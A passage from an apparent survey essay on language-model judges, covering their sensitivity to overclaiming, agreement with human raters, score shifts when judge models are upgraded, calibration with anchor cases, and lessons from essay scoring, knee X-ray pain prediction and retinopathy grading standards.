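| Removing a condition | 37.9% |
| Turning one observation into a general property | 35.8% |
| Widening the population | 29.9% |
| Adding an intensifier, such as "substantially" | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge, such as "may" | 21.0% |
| Irrelevant edits, on average | 5.5% |

The judges responded to overclaiming, since relevant edits changed their verdicts about six times as often as irrelevant ones. But they missed about two-thirds of the relevant edits, and were especially likely to miss claims that had only become more confident. If a journal used one of these judges to enforce a written standard of "no claim beyond the evidence", many claims that should say "may" but don't would get through.

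All seven were low-cost models, and their results varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an R of 0.561 and Llama 4 Scout only 0.093, so the strongest models might do much better. The cut-offs also limited sensitivity, because a judge that reacted to more irrelevant edits would probably catch more relevant ones too.

### What agreement with people shows

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges using about 541,000 judgments. One of their three benchmarks, MT-Bench, consists of pairs of chatbot answers that people have already compared. Each judge agreed with people on 79–85% of the pairs, but kappa was only 0.38–0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement.

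Chance can't explain all of it. If verdicts are split evenly between the first answer, the second answer and a tie, chance agreement is about one-third. An agreement rate of 85% would then give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. But the agreement rate leaves out pairs that people called ties, and kappa apparently includes them. If so, much of the disagreement is over pairs that people considered equally good, which is where one would expect a difference in standards to show.

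Repeating the test wouldn't reveal this kind of problem. Qwen 3 8B, the most repeatable judge in the study, gave almost exactly the same verdicts each time, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though the researchers showed every pair in both orders.

Human votes can also be a poor guide to how well an answer meets a rubric. Chen and colleagues trained a simple program on surface features such as length and punctuation, and it matched 67% of the human votes on MT-Bench, compared with 50% for guessing. Judges may agree with people partly because both favour answers that look a certain way. Even if people sincerely prefer such answers, this agreement wouldn't show that a judge can apply a rubric about correctness.

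Another weakness is that the correlation with Chatbot Arena drops sharply among systems with similar scores. Xu and colleagues measured it with Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the current version of AlpacaEval, tau was 0.869 across all systems, so about 93% of pairs were in the same order. For systems less than two points apart on AlpacaEval, a typical improvement in recent papers, tau was 0.196, so the rankings agreed on only about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. For Arena-Hard, tau fell from 0.773 to 0.207.

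A drop like this is expected. With 805 questions, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a two-point difference can easily be luck. Human rankings are also least certain when systems are close. The drop is therefore weak evidence that judges use a different standard from people. But it undermines the usual proof that they use the same one, because that proof relies heavily on pairs of systems that are far apart in quality, whereas developers use judges to choose between nearly identical versions.

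The choice of reference model can also change the ranking. If the reference is much better than two other systems, both lose almost every comparison and score near zero, even if one is clearly better than the other. Xu and colleagues also recalculated a Chatbot Arena ranking from human votes alone, using only comparisons with a single reference model. For each of the ten reference models they tried, the correlation with the official ranking was below 0.6. Using fewer votes adds noise, but the example shows that a benchmark can differ from people's overall preferences even when people make all the judgements.

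### When experts disagree

No answer key exists for deciding which of two research proposals is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

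Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair of researchers only 53% of the time. After the discussions, it matched 68% of the time when the researcher felt strongly confident. The final benchmark keeps only confident judgements with a gap of at least two points between the proposals, which leaves 92 comparisons. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time.

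The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the worst matched about 41%. With so few comparisons, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so most of the models were indistinguishable from guessing. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

Inconsistent labels explain only part of the models' poor results. Suppose the researchers' scores reflect a shared preference, and each researcher independently matches it with probability p. Two researchers agree when both match it or both miss it, so p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77, and p is about 0.87. A perfect judge of the shared preference would match about 87% of the labels. A model that matches 60% of the labels would match the shared preference about 64% of the time.

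The models also seem not to have followed part of the rubric. Each proposal responded to a question, such as how to anticipate new kinds of attack. Under the rubric, graders were not supposed to focus on how well the proposal answered it. But when both proposals responded to the same question, the models' explanations suggested that the question drove 42% of their predictions. Removing it from the prompt raised accuracy on these comparisons by 17 percentage points, but there were only 18 of them, so this is about three more correct answers per model.

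A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Before the discussions, the researchers had 90 minutes for each batch of 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. They might have agreed more often with more time, but they hardly agreed on typical comparisons, so there was no clear category boundary for a model to preserve. A funder that let one model make such decisions would apply a single taste to every applicant, in place of several researchers' differing tastes.

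### Judges that check other judges

Because expert labels are expensive, researchers often check a judge against other judges. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, reports a kappa of about 0.86 between judges on whether citations support an answer. This is good evidence that the grades don't depend much on which model gives them. But as with the two models that scored colitis videos, this comparison would miss errors that the judges share.

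If five judges are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 94% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, they agree perfectly, but the vote is still right only 80% of the time. Language models learn from similar text and often receive the same rubric, so they may well share mistakes. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) attributes much of the agreement between language model judges to a shared preference for superficial features, and warns that using the same rubric structure can inflate agreement further.

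In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four LLM judges and independent clinicians assessed whether 50 AI answers responded appropriately when important information was missing. The stricter clinician accepted 52% of the answers. Every judge accepted more, by 14 to 32 percentage points, so a majority vote among the judges couldn't remove the difference. The clinician may have been too strict, and the sample was small. But a hospital that replaced this clinician with the four judges would have accepted many more answers as safe, even with the same written standard.

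Even a standard reliability statistic can be misleading about a language model judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one set of answers, using a formula that psychologists apply to exams. Perfectly correct verdicts on the same answers had a reliability of 0.5231, so the statistic mostly described the answers and would have made a flawless judge look mediocre.

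### Tasks that judges handle well

Judges do best when an answer is objectively right or wrong. JudgeBench contains 350 comparisons in areas such as mathematics and coding, labelled by correctness. Norman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, matched 96% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.88. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a kappa of 0.31. Much of this improvement probably comes from better problem-solving, since a model that can work out the answer can also recognise it.

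The best judges also matched about 95% of the labels on RewardBench, which pairs a good answer with a worse one. Chen and colleagues found that always picking the shorter answer would be right in 60% of these pairs, so length can't account for most of the judges' success. Early judges were well known for favouring long answers, but Norman and colleagues tested 21 models on MT-Bench and found almost no such preference in any of them.

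Language model judges can also apply a narrow rubric that people interpret consistently. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether AI systems respect research integrity when users phrase requests to get around it. Three people labelled 1,000 responses using the same rubric as the judges, and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.85–0.89. Two LLM judges agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.94 on more than 20,000 responses. The judges agreed least with the human consensus on covert requests, where the people also agreed least with each other. This suggests that the judges were responding to much the same property as the people.

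For factual questions, an LLM judge can be more accurate than the measure it replaces. Researchers used to rely on ROUGE to test programs that detect hallucinations, or made-up facts. ROUGE scores an answer by the words it shares with a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words can count as a hallucination. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, found that an LLM judge matched human labels much better than ROUGE did. When they evaluated the detectors with the judge instead of ROUGE, the measured performance of one common method fell by as much as 45.9%.

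## What happens to the standard when the judge model is replaced?

Anyone who grades with a language model will eventually have to change models, because providers keep releasing new ones and withdrawing old ones. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, became unavailable while Sunkavalli (2026) was comparing twelve judges of student essays for *LLM Judges as Raters*. The replacement usually gets the same prompt, rubric and pass mark, so the written standard stays the same.

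In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) found that some new versions of judge models were harsher, others were more lenient, and one gave nearly everything the same score. These results contradict the assumption, common among people who plan for such a switch, that a newer judge will be harsher.

### Three ways a judge can change

Zhang and Yang describe a judge with a formula:

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

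In this formula, x is a case, such as a research proposal, and s(x) is its score. The list z(x) gives the judge's assessment of the case on each criterion, such as soundness, evidence and novelty. The list w gives the weight of each criterion, and w · z(x) is the weighted total. The offset b raises or lowers every total by the same amount, and g converts the result to the reporting scale without changing the order of the cases. Only the score can be observed, so the formula is a way to classify changes and doesn't describe what happens inside a language model.

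Suppose the old judge gives soundness and novelty equal weight, and a funder accepts proposals that score at least 7. These are invented scores for four proposals under the old judge and three possible replacements:

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old judge | Moved origin | Changed order | Lost resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8.5 | 7 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
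| C | 5 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| D | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6.5 | 7 |

If the origin moves, b falls by 1 and only A still passes. The funder can restore the old decisions by lowering the cut-off to 6.

The order changes if the new judge weights soundness at 75% and novelty at 25%. C now fails and ranks below D. B and C both scored 7 under the old judge but now score 8 and 6, so no formula based only on the old score can produce the new ones.

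When resolution is lost, g is almost flat, so every total rounds to 7 and all four proposals pass. The judge may assess soundness and novelty as well as ever, but its assessments no longer affect the score.

Zhang and Yang prove when a conversion formula exists. If the new weights are just the old ones multiplied by a positive constant c, one can work back from the old score to the weighted total, then apply the new judge's offset and scale:

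new score = g_new(c × (g_old⁻¹(old score) − b_old) + b_new)

The function g_old⁻¹ undoes the old judge's conversion. If the weights change in any other way and the cases are varied enough, the new judge will keep some pairs in order and reverse others, so any formula that preserves order will get some pairs wrong. When resolution is lost, a formula exists, but it is useless because it converts every old score to the same number.

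### Three upgrades and 348 proposals

To see which of these changes occur in practice, Zhang and Yang collected 348 research proposals derived from machine learning conference submissions. They had human reviewers' soundness scores and confirmed defects for these proposals. They set aside 48 proposals as anchors, including 12 clean and 12 flawed ones.

They compared three pairs of successive models: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2. Anyone can download these models, so the researchers could fix the exact weights as well as the prompts and proposals. They also preregistered each stage, recording the prompts and planned analyses before collecting any of its scores.

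| Upgrade | Average change in score | Top 30% replaced | Pairs of proposals tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | 86% |

Some turnover would happen without an upgrade, because a judge that scores the same proposals twice doesn't pick exactly the same top 30%. In a separate analysis, Zhang and Yang compared the turnover between versions with the turnover between two runs of one version. The upgrade added 12 percentage points to turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

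The change in Qwen's scores was mostly a uniform shift. The new version was about 0.3 SD more lenient on both the anchors and the larger pool. A straight-line conversion fitted to 40 or more randomly chosen proposals typically removed about three-quarters of the average gap.

Gemma's average score changed little between versions because large changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. The new version was stricter by 0.80 SD on the third of proposals that human reviewers rated lowest, but more lenient by 0.20 SD on the middle third and by 0.43 SD on the highest-rated third. Zhang and Yang treat this reversal as the clearest sign that the new version orders proposals differently. However, a judge that kept the same order and only spread its scores more widely would show the same pattern, and a formula could correct for that. The rankings are better evidence that the order changed.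 The two Gemma versions agreed with each other much less (a Kendall's tau of 0.51) than either agreed with itself on a second run (0.70 and 0.82).

For both Qwen and Gemma, a straight-line formula removed less than 8% of the variation in how much individual proposals moved. Qwen's shifts had a reliability of only 0.25 across the two rounds of scoring, so they were mostly noise, which no formula can remove. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the formula failed for Qwen. Gemma's shifts had a reliability of 0.81, so the formula failed to account for variation that was mostly real.

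Gemma's new ranking may well be an improvement. The new version separated clean anchors from flawed ones by 3.92 SD, compared with 1.00 for the old version, and its scores followed the reviewers' soundness ratings more closely than the other five judges' scores did. A funder that rejected the new version because it disagreed with the old one would keep the worse judge.

### How Mistral lost its scale

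Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score, so the 59% turnover in its top 30% depends heavily on how a program breaks ties. The separate analysis implies a turnover of only about 34%. The old version's results also varied, with 38% of its top 30% changing between two runs.

The model was still reading the proposals, since it wrote a different, specific explanation for each one, but it gave nearly all of them the same score. When Zhang and Yang asked it to list defects without giving a score, it found more in flawed anchors than in clean ones, which its predecessor had not done. The fault was therefore in how it converted its assessments into scores.

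Changing the randomness of the model's output made no difference, but rewording the rubric without changing its meaning partly restored the spread of scores. The same model worked as a judge of computer code, although it was much more lenient than its predecessor. Whether a judge works depends on the model, the wording of the prompt and the kind of case, so a team that has checked a new model on code can't assume it will work on research proposals.

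### Is the new judge just better informed?

A newer model might score a proposal differently because it has more information about the subject. If so, giving both versions the same information should bring their scores closer. Zhang and Yang tested this with Qwen and Gemma, using short lists of neutral facts that another model had extracted from each proposal.

The facts narrowed the gap by 0.06 SD on average. This could be chance, and the results rule out an effect of 0.14 SD or more. Irrelevant background facts narrowed the gap by 0.11 to 0.17 SD, so adding text seems to have mattered more than what the text contained.

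This doesn't entirely rule out differences in knowledge, since the neutral facts covered only about 5% of the defects reviewers confirmed. A list of specific defects covered 29% and narrowed Qwen's gap on flawed proposals by 0.33 SD, but it made little difference for Gemma or Mistral. Nobody has yet tried evidence written by experts.

### From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5

Many teams use judges hosted by a provider, so Zhang and Yang also compared dated versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was stricter by 0.45 SD on the anchors and by 0.73 SD on a pool of 220 proposals, but it still separated clean proposals from flawed ones well.

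With a cut-off of 6, the two versions gave different accept-or-reject decisions for 33% of the pool, or about 72 proposals. The researchers then used the anchors to fit a conversion that never reverses the order of two scores. Applying it to GPT-5.4's scores reduced the disagreement to 19%, or about 42 proposals. They calculated this improvement after seeing the planned results, so it is weaker evidence than a preregistered finding.

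The conversion kept the proposals in the same order, so it could not change which ones were in GPT-5.4's top 30%. It would help a funder that accepts every proposal above a fixed score, but not one that can fund only the best 66.

The formula also moved the old scores towards the new judge's scale, which makes GPT-5.5's stricter boundary the reference. A funder wanting to keep the old boundary would have to lower the cut-off for GPT-5.5 instead, much as plant offices chose a new probability level for the new version of COYU.

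In a fifth comparison, DeepSeek's more capable "pro" model was 0.42 SD more lenient than its "flash" model on the same anchors. The newer or stronger judge was clearly more lenient in three of the five pairs and clearly stricter in one. The average change in the remaining pair, Gemma, was uncertain.

### Checking a judge before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose a test that takes about 200 calls to the judges, using anchors from the field where the new judge will work. A team goes through three questions in this order:

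| Question | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Has the judge lost resolution? | Over half the scores are identical, or clean and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 SD apart | Don't use the new judge |
| Has the order changed? | The two versions' rankings agree less than two runs of either version do | Rescore the cases with the new judge, or keep the old one |
| Has the origin moved? | The versions disagree on over 10% of accept-or-reject decisions | Convert the scores with a formula fitted to the anchors |

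The test for lost resolution looks useful, since it flagged Mistral and passed the other pairs. Both warning signs are needed, because Mistral's clean and flawed anchors were 0.24 SD apart, close enough to the threshold that a test on a different sample of anchors would have missed the problem about half the time.

The test for a changed order seems too sensitive. Qwen's two versions agreed with each other less than either agreed with itself, and the same was true of Gemma's and GPT's. A team that followed the table literally would rescore everything in all three cases. But Zhang and Yang recommend calibration for GPT, and when they tested their procedure on the GPT and DeepSeek pairs, they applied only the thresholds for lost resolution and a moved origin. A team would probably do better to decide in advance how many changed selections it can tolerate.

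Rescoring every case with the new judge puts them all on the same scale, so a funder doesn't compare one applicant's old score with another's new one. But the funder then relies on the new judge's ranking, and rescoring doesn't show that this ranking is better than the old one.

Zhang and Yang also acknowledge that they settled the thresholds after seeing some of the data, that the main study covers only three upgrades and one kind of text, and that nobody has tried the test on a switch the researchers didn't choose. The anchors also overstated Gemma's average shift (0.30 SD, against 0.11 on the pool) and understated GPT's. The researchers say about 24 anchors are enough for a healthy judge if they include both clean and flawed cases, but a result near a threshold needs a larger check.

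The formula also assumes that both versions assess each criterion the same way. To check this, the researchers had another model compare the written explanations for proposals whose score had moved by at least a point. The two versions gave substantially the same assessment in 46% of these cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. In the other cases, the new version had apparently found different strengths and weaknesses, which a formula that adjusts only the score cannot correct for.

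### The cost of keeping the old judge

A team that can download its judge model could avoid the problem by never replacing it. But the answers the judge grades will change as AI systems improve, and an old judge may not grade them accurately.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, studied this by training small models as judges. Each judge received a right and a wrong answer to a question and had to pick the right one. The researchers trained some judges on answers from weaker, mostly older models and others on answers from stronger ones.

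Every judge trained on the weaker models' answers did worse on the stronger models' answers. Part of this drop may be because a stronger model's mistakes are probably harder to spot, regardless of the judge's age. Comparing judges on the same answers is fairer. On the stronger models' answers, judges trained on such answers did up to 7.6 percentage points better than judges trained on the weaker models' answers.

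The newer judges were also about as accurate as the old ones on the weaker models' answers. Singh and colleagues conclude that the newer judges can replace the old ones with little loss. That conclusion is reasonable for overall accuracy, but two judges that are each right 70% of the time can still disagree about many individual answers. The experiments used questions with known solutions, so they don't show how quickly a judge of research proposals or essays goes out of date.

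### Are newer judges more accurate?

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) studied two kinds of upgrade, to a larger model and to a newer release. They tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 on four sets of answers that people had labelled.

The only reliable improvement from one model to the next was between the two smallest Qwen3 models, in two of the four datasets. In one of them, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. No MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before, and accuracy on the paired comparisons never changed by more than 2.2 percentage points.

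MiniMax's verdicts may have changed despite these small differences, since an upgrade that corrected 100 verdicts and introduced 100 new errors would leave accuracy unchanged.

The order of the answers affected stronger judges less. When Yang and colleagues swapped the two answers, the smallest Qwen3 model changed 32% of its verdicts, and the stronger MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7%.

Sunkavalli measured harshness directly, using 977 Brazilian practice essays with human marks out of 1,000. All five version changes shifted the average mark:

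| Change of judge | Average change in mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two equally good year groups, the second group would appear to have done 133 points worse. Sonnet 4.6's marks averaged 189 points below the human marks, compared with 56 below for Sonnet 4.5. Nova 2 Lite's marks were closer to the human marks than its predecessor's, within 23 points instead of 148 below.

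Correlation, the usual validation statistic, would not have shown most of this, because it is unaffected by a constant difference. The twelve judges in the study differed in average mark by up to 219 points, but their correlations with the human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56.

Sunkavalli found that 100 essays with human marks were enough to remove almost all of the false decline between the two Sonnet versions. But many individual pass or fail decisions were still wrong after calibration. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite at first failed 56% of all the essays when their human marks were high enough to pass. After calibration it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong. Some of those errors may be in the human marks instead, since each essay had only one set and nobody could check how consistent the markers were.

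### A public benchmark under two graders

MultiChallenge, a public benchmark from the company Scale, tests whether AI systems use information from earlier in a conversation. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reported results for eight models using both the benchmark's default grader and OpenAI's o3-mini.

| Model | Default grader | o3-mini as grader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
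| o1 | 44.9% | 52.9% | +8.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 43.8% | 50.1% | +6.3 |
| o3-mini | 39.9% | 50.2% | +10.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 46.2% | +7.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.8% | 42.2% | +6.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.8% | 39.9% | +12.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.3% | 25.6% | +5.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 15.0% | 31.1% | +16.1 |

Every model scored higher with o3-mini as the grader. If a company required at least 40%, two models would pass with the default grader and five with o3-mini. GPT-4.1's lead over GPT-4o, which OpenAI advertised as 10.5 points, shrank to 6.3.

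The ranking changed much less than the scores. Only two neighbouring pairs of models swapped places. In one of these swaps, o3-mini, which was now grading its own answers, moved 0.1 points ahead of GPT-4.5. This is weak evidence of self-preference, because two other models gained more than o3-mini did.

*Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for personalised AI, had a similar result when its developers replaced GPT-5.4-mini with GPT-5.6-sol as the judge. Most of the eleven models got lower scores on answerable questions. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.91 on the main measure but only 0.66 on the share of answerable questions that models got right. The 0.91 may overstate how closely the two judges agreed, since a simple keyword rule graded the unanswerable questions both times.

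A benchmark's results can also change when its scoring rule changes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in autumn 2026 the leaderboard site redefined its score for how reliably models use a computer's command line. The score now measures failures per command, and a session without failures counts in a model's favour. Many models' results shifted after the change. Arena announced the new rule, gave its reasons and promised to recalculate earlier scores, so this was an open revision of the standard, not criterion drift.

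### Scientists who score the same idea twice

Human experts' standards also change. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, each researcher rated six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea, which was repeated the second time without warning.

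The repeated idea gained an average of 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance. Individual ratings were much less stable, and the researchers calculated that a person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points before one could be confident that their opinion had changed. Participants gave criteria such as originality and clarity roughly the same importance throughout. In the formula for a judge, the weights were stable, the offset may have moved slightly, and the random error was large. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the word "drifts" in the title.

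Zhang and colleagues also tuned a language model to the first round of ratings and used it to choose the AI-generated ideas for the second round. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set. After they subtracted each person's change in rating for the repeated idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16 points, with a margin of error of about 0.6 either way. They conclude that the improvement disappeared, but a real gain of 0.29 is within the margin of error.

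A single version of a language model is probably more consistent than these scientists were. In Zhang and Yang's study, repeated scores from the same judge had a kappa of 0.86 to 0.93. The scientists' ratings on individual criteria reached 0.63 at most, although they had weeks between ratings and the models did not. But if a hundred funders use the same judge and the provider replaces it, the boundary can move for all their applicants on the same day. When one scientist on a panel becomes more lenient, the others may not, so the panel's average moves only a little.

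## What should a machine be tested against before it replaces experts?

Machines are usually tested against the experts' own past decisions. A machine that reproduces those decisions keeps the category boundary where it was, but it also repeats the experts' mistakes. A team can instead test the machine against other evidence, such as what later happened to patients. This may reveal the mistakes, but correcting them means that identical cases can be decided differently this year than last year.

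### The case for continuity

Suppose two breeders have equally distinctive roses. One applies in March and gets a breeder's right. The other applies in October, after the office has bought a new program, and is refused. The second breeder had no way of knowing that the program had made refusal more likely, because the treaty had not changed. If the roses are similar enough, the first breeder may even be able to stop the second from selling. Plant offices avoided most of this problem by matching the new version of COYU to earlier decisions.

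Keeping the same standard also keeps figures comparable over time. If a health service changes how it grades a disease, its records may show a rise or fall in the disease that never happened.

The best argument for continuing to test machines against experts' decisions is probably that those decisions reflect a lot that nobody wrote into the standard, such as which mistakes do the most harm. Other targets, such as survival or reported pain, have errors too, and the testers may understand those errors less well.

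### The case for revision

If experts disagree, there may be no single old standard to preserve. For example, whether a patient's liver disease counted as resolved could depend on which specialist read the slide. Equal treatment can also be a reason to change the standard. If the old scale systematically underrated some patients, keeping it would underrate similar patients in the future.

Emma Pierson and colleagues investigated a possible case of this in 2021. Radiologists use X-rays to grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. Either something outside the knee, such as stress, makes their pain worse, or the scale misses damage inside the knee.

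The researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 knee X-rays from 2,877 people. Its main task was to predict each patient's own pain score for the knee, from 0 (worst) to 100, rather than the radiologist's grade. They tested it on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 other people. Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'.

| Adjusting for | Remaining gap in pain | Share of gap accounted for |
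|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.6 points | – |
| Radiologist's grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 points | 43% |

The network also accounted for more of the gaps by income (32% against 16%) and education (30% against 8%) than the grade did. Among patients with the same pain at the start, those whose predictions were one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain later.

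To see how this could affect treatment, Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule under which patients with both severe pain and severe osteoarthritis would be considered for knee replacement. They set the network's cut-off so that it classed as many knees as severe as the radiologists had with grades of 3 or 4. The share of Black patients' knees that qualified was 11% under the radiologists' grades and 22% under the network's. Because the total number of severe knees stayed the same, for every knee the network added, it dropped one that the radiologists had called severe, and some of the dropped knees may belong to people in severe pain.

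*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* considers its case study, the knee study, novel because the researchers built an algorithm specifically to remedy a health disparity. The algorithm predicts pain, which is not the same as measuring damage. It accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and nobody knows which features of the knee it used. The researchers also had no data on whether surgery benefits the patients the algorithm would add, and they called this part of the analysis speculative.

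Another objection is that the knee network may have been recognising patients' race. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) discusses a study in which neural networks did this from chest X-rays and other images, something radiologists apparently cannot do. If the knee network did it too, it could predict more pain for Black patients without finding anything wrong with their knees, so it would not explain the gap.

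Pierson and colleagues found that the network predicted pain better than the grade did even within racial groups. That shows it found something real in the images, though it might have used race as well. In a stronger test, they retrained it without any Black patients, so that it could not learn that Black patients report more pain. This version still accounted for about a fifth of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Versions trained on equally large but diverse sets averaged 4.9 times as much as the grade. So roughly half of the effect seems not to depend on learning that Black patients report more pain. The other half could come from recognizing kinds of damage that are more common in Black patients, or from recognizing race itself.

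### Which expert decisions count?

A team that chooses continuity must still decide whose decisions to use and how to settle disagreements. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) showed how much these choices matter for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can cause loss of sight. Doctors grade photographs of the retina as showing no, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative disease. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 images independently, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus.

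| Reference standard | Images with any retinopathy | Moderate or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote before discussion | 264 | 195 |
| Consensus after discussion | 335 | 210 |

When the same three people graded the same images by discussion instead of by voting, the share of images they judged to show retinopathy rose from 14.6% to 18.5%, a 27% increase. Yet the weighted kappa between the two sets of grades was 0.91, which most researchers would consider excellent.

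Some of the difference arose because the specialists examined the images more closely. Microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels, are easy to miss, and missing them was the most common reason a separate group of three ophthalmologists differed from the consensus. In their discussions, the specialists also agreed on more precise definitions, because the written ones were unclear about some cases, such as whether an image with many haemorrhages was moderate or severe. They had also been using different rules for referring patients with swelling at the centre of the retina. Some counted fatty deposits up to two disc diameters from the centre, while the protocol for these images set the limit at one.

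All three specialists said afterwards that they had been more precise than doctors usually are in practice. Their consensus therefore probably describes the retina better, but clinics were applying a different standard. A machine that matches the consensus perfectly can still change the threshold applied to patients.

The reference standard also affected what the researchers could learn about their program. Sharper images raised its area under the curve for detecting mild or worse disease from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus. The gain was less than one percentage point against the majority vote, so with that standard alone they might have concluded that sharper images weren't worth the trouble.

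### How close is close enough?

An ordinary significance test is a poor way to approve a replacement, because a small study can easily find no significant difference between the experts and a much worse machine. A non-inferiority test instead requires evidence that the machine is not unacceptably worse. The team first sets a margin, the largest loss in performance it would accept, and the machine passes only if the data rule out a loss that large.

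Suppose the experts match the reference standard in 85% of cases and the machine in 83%, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from 6 points worse to 2 points better. The machine fails if the margin is 5 points, because a loss of 6 is still plausible, but it passes if the margin is 10. Since the choice of margin can decide the result, a team should base it on the harm that errors cause and set it before seeing the results.

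Margins can also add up. If each new version only has to come within 5 points of its predecessor, the score could fall by almost 20 points over four replacements, even though each one passed. Comparing every version with the original reference standard prevents this.

Testing companies had to set limits of this kind for automated essay scoring long before chatbots existed. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012) proposed a framework for high-stakes tests with three well-known thresholds:

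- The weighted kappa between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- It should be no more than 0.10 below the kappa between two human markers.
- The machine's average score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average.

A tighter limit of 0.10 standard deviations applies to differences within subgroups of candidates. Measures like these are still in official use. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* uses exact agreement, weighted kappa and standardized differences to evaluate scoring on the state's school tests.

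The second threshold allows for disagreement between human markers, but a machine can agree with a marker more closely than another marker does. If two markers' scores correlate at 0.5 because each makes independent errors, a machine that gave every essay its true score would correlate with either marker at √0.5, or about 0.71. A machine that only reaches 0.5 may be about as unreliable as one marker.

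### A machine that passes every threshold

None of the three thresholds depends on the pass mark. Suppose human markers score 1,000 essays on a scale of 1 to 4, with a pass mark of 3. The machine gives a 3 to half of the essays that the humans scored 2 and to three-quarters of those they scored 4. It agrees with the humans on all the others.

| Score | Human markers | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
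| 2 | 300 | 150 |
| 3 | 300 | 600 |
| 4 | 200 | 50 |
| **Passes** | **500** | **650** |

The average score is 2.5 both times, because 150 essays gained a point and 150 lost one. The weighted kappa is 0.83, well above the 0.70 threshold, and if two human markers agree at 0.85, the machine meets the second threshold as well. But the pass rate has risen from 50% to 65%, because the essays that gained a point moved from fail to pass, while those that lost one still pass.

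This machine gives few high marks and scores cases near the pass mark too high. Averaging over the whole scale hides this, because the machine hasn't become more lenient overall, unlike the one in the earlier example of 1,000 cases.

Something similar happened in the retina study, where the program's weighted kappa with the consensus was 0.84, the same as that of the best of the three ophthalmologists. That ophthalmologist's error rates imply that they graded about 172 of the 1,813 images as moderate or worse. The consensus put 210 images in that range, and the program put 327 there. Krause and colleagues had deliberately made the program very sensitive, because missing a case is the worse mistake in screening, and they published the full table of grades. But a hospital that looked only at kappa might not expect the program to make nearly twice as many referrals as the ophthalmologist.

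### Could the machine replace one of the experts?

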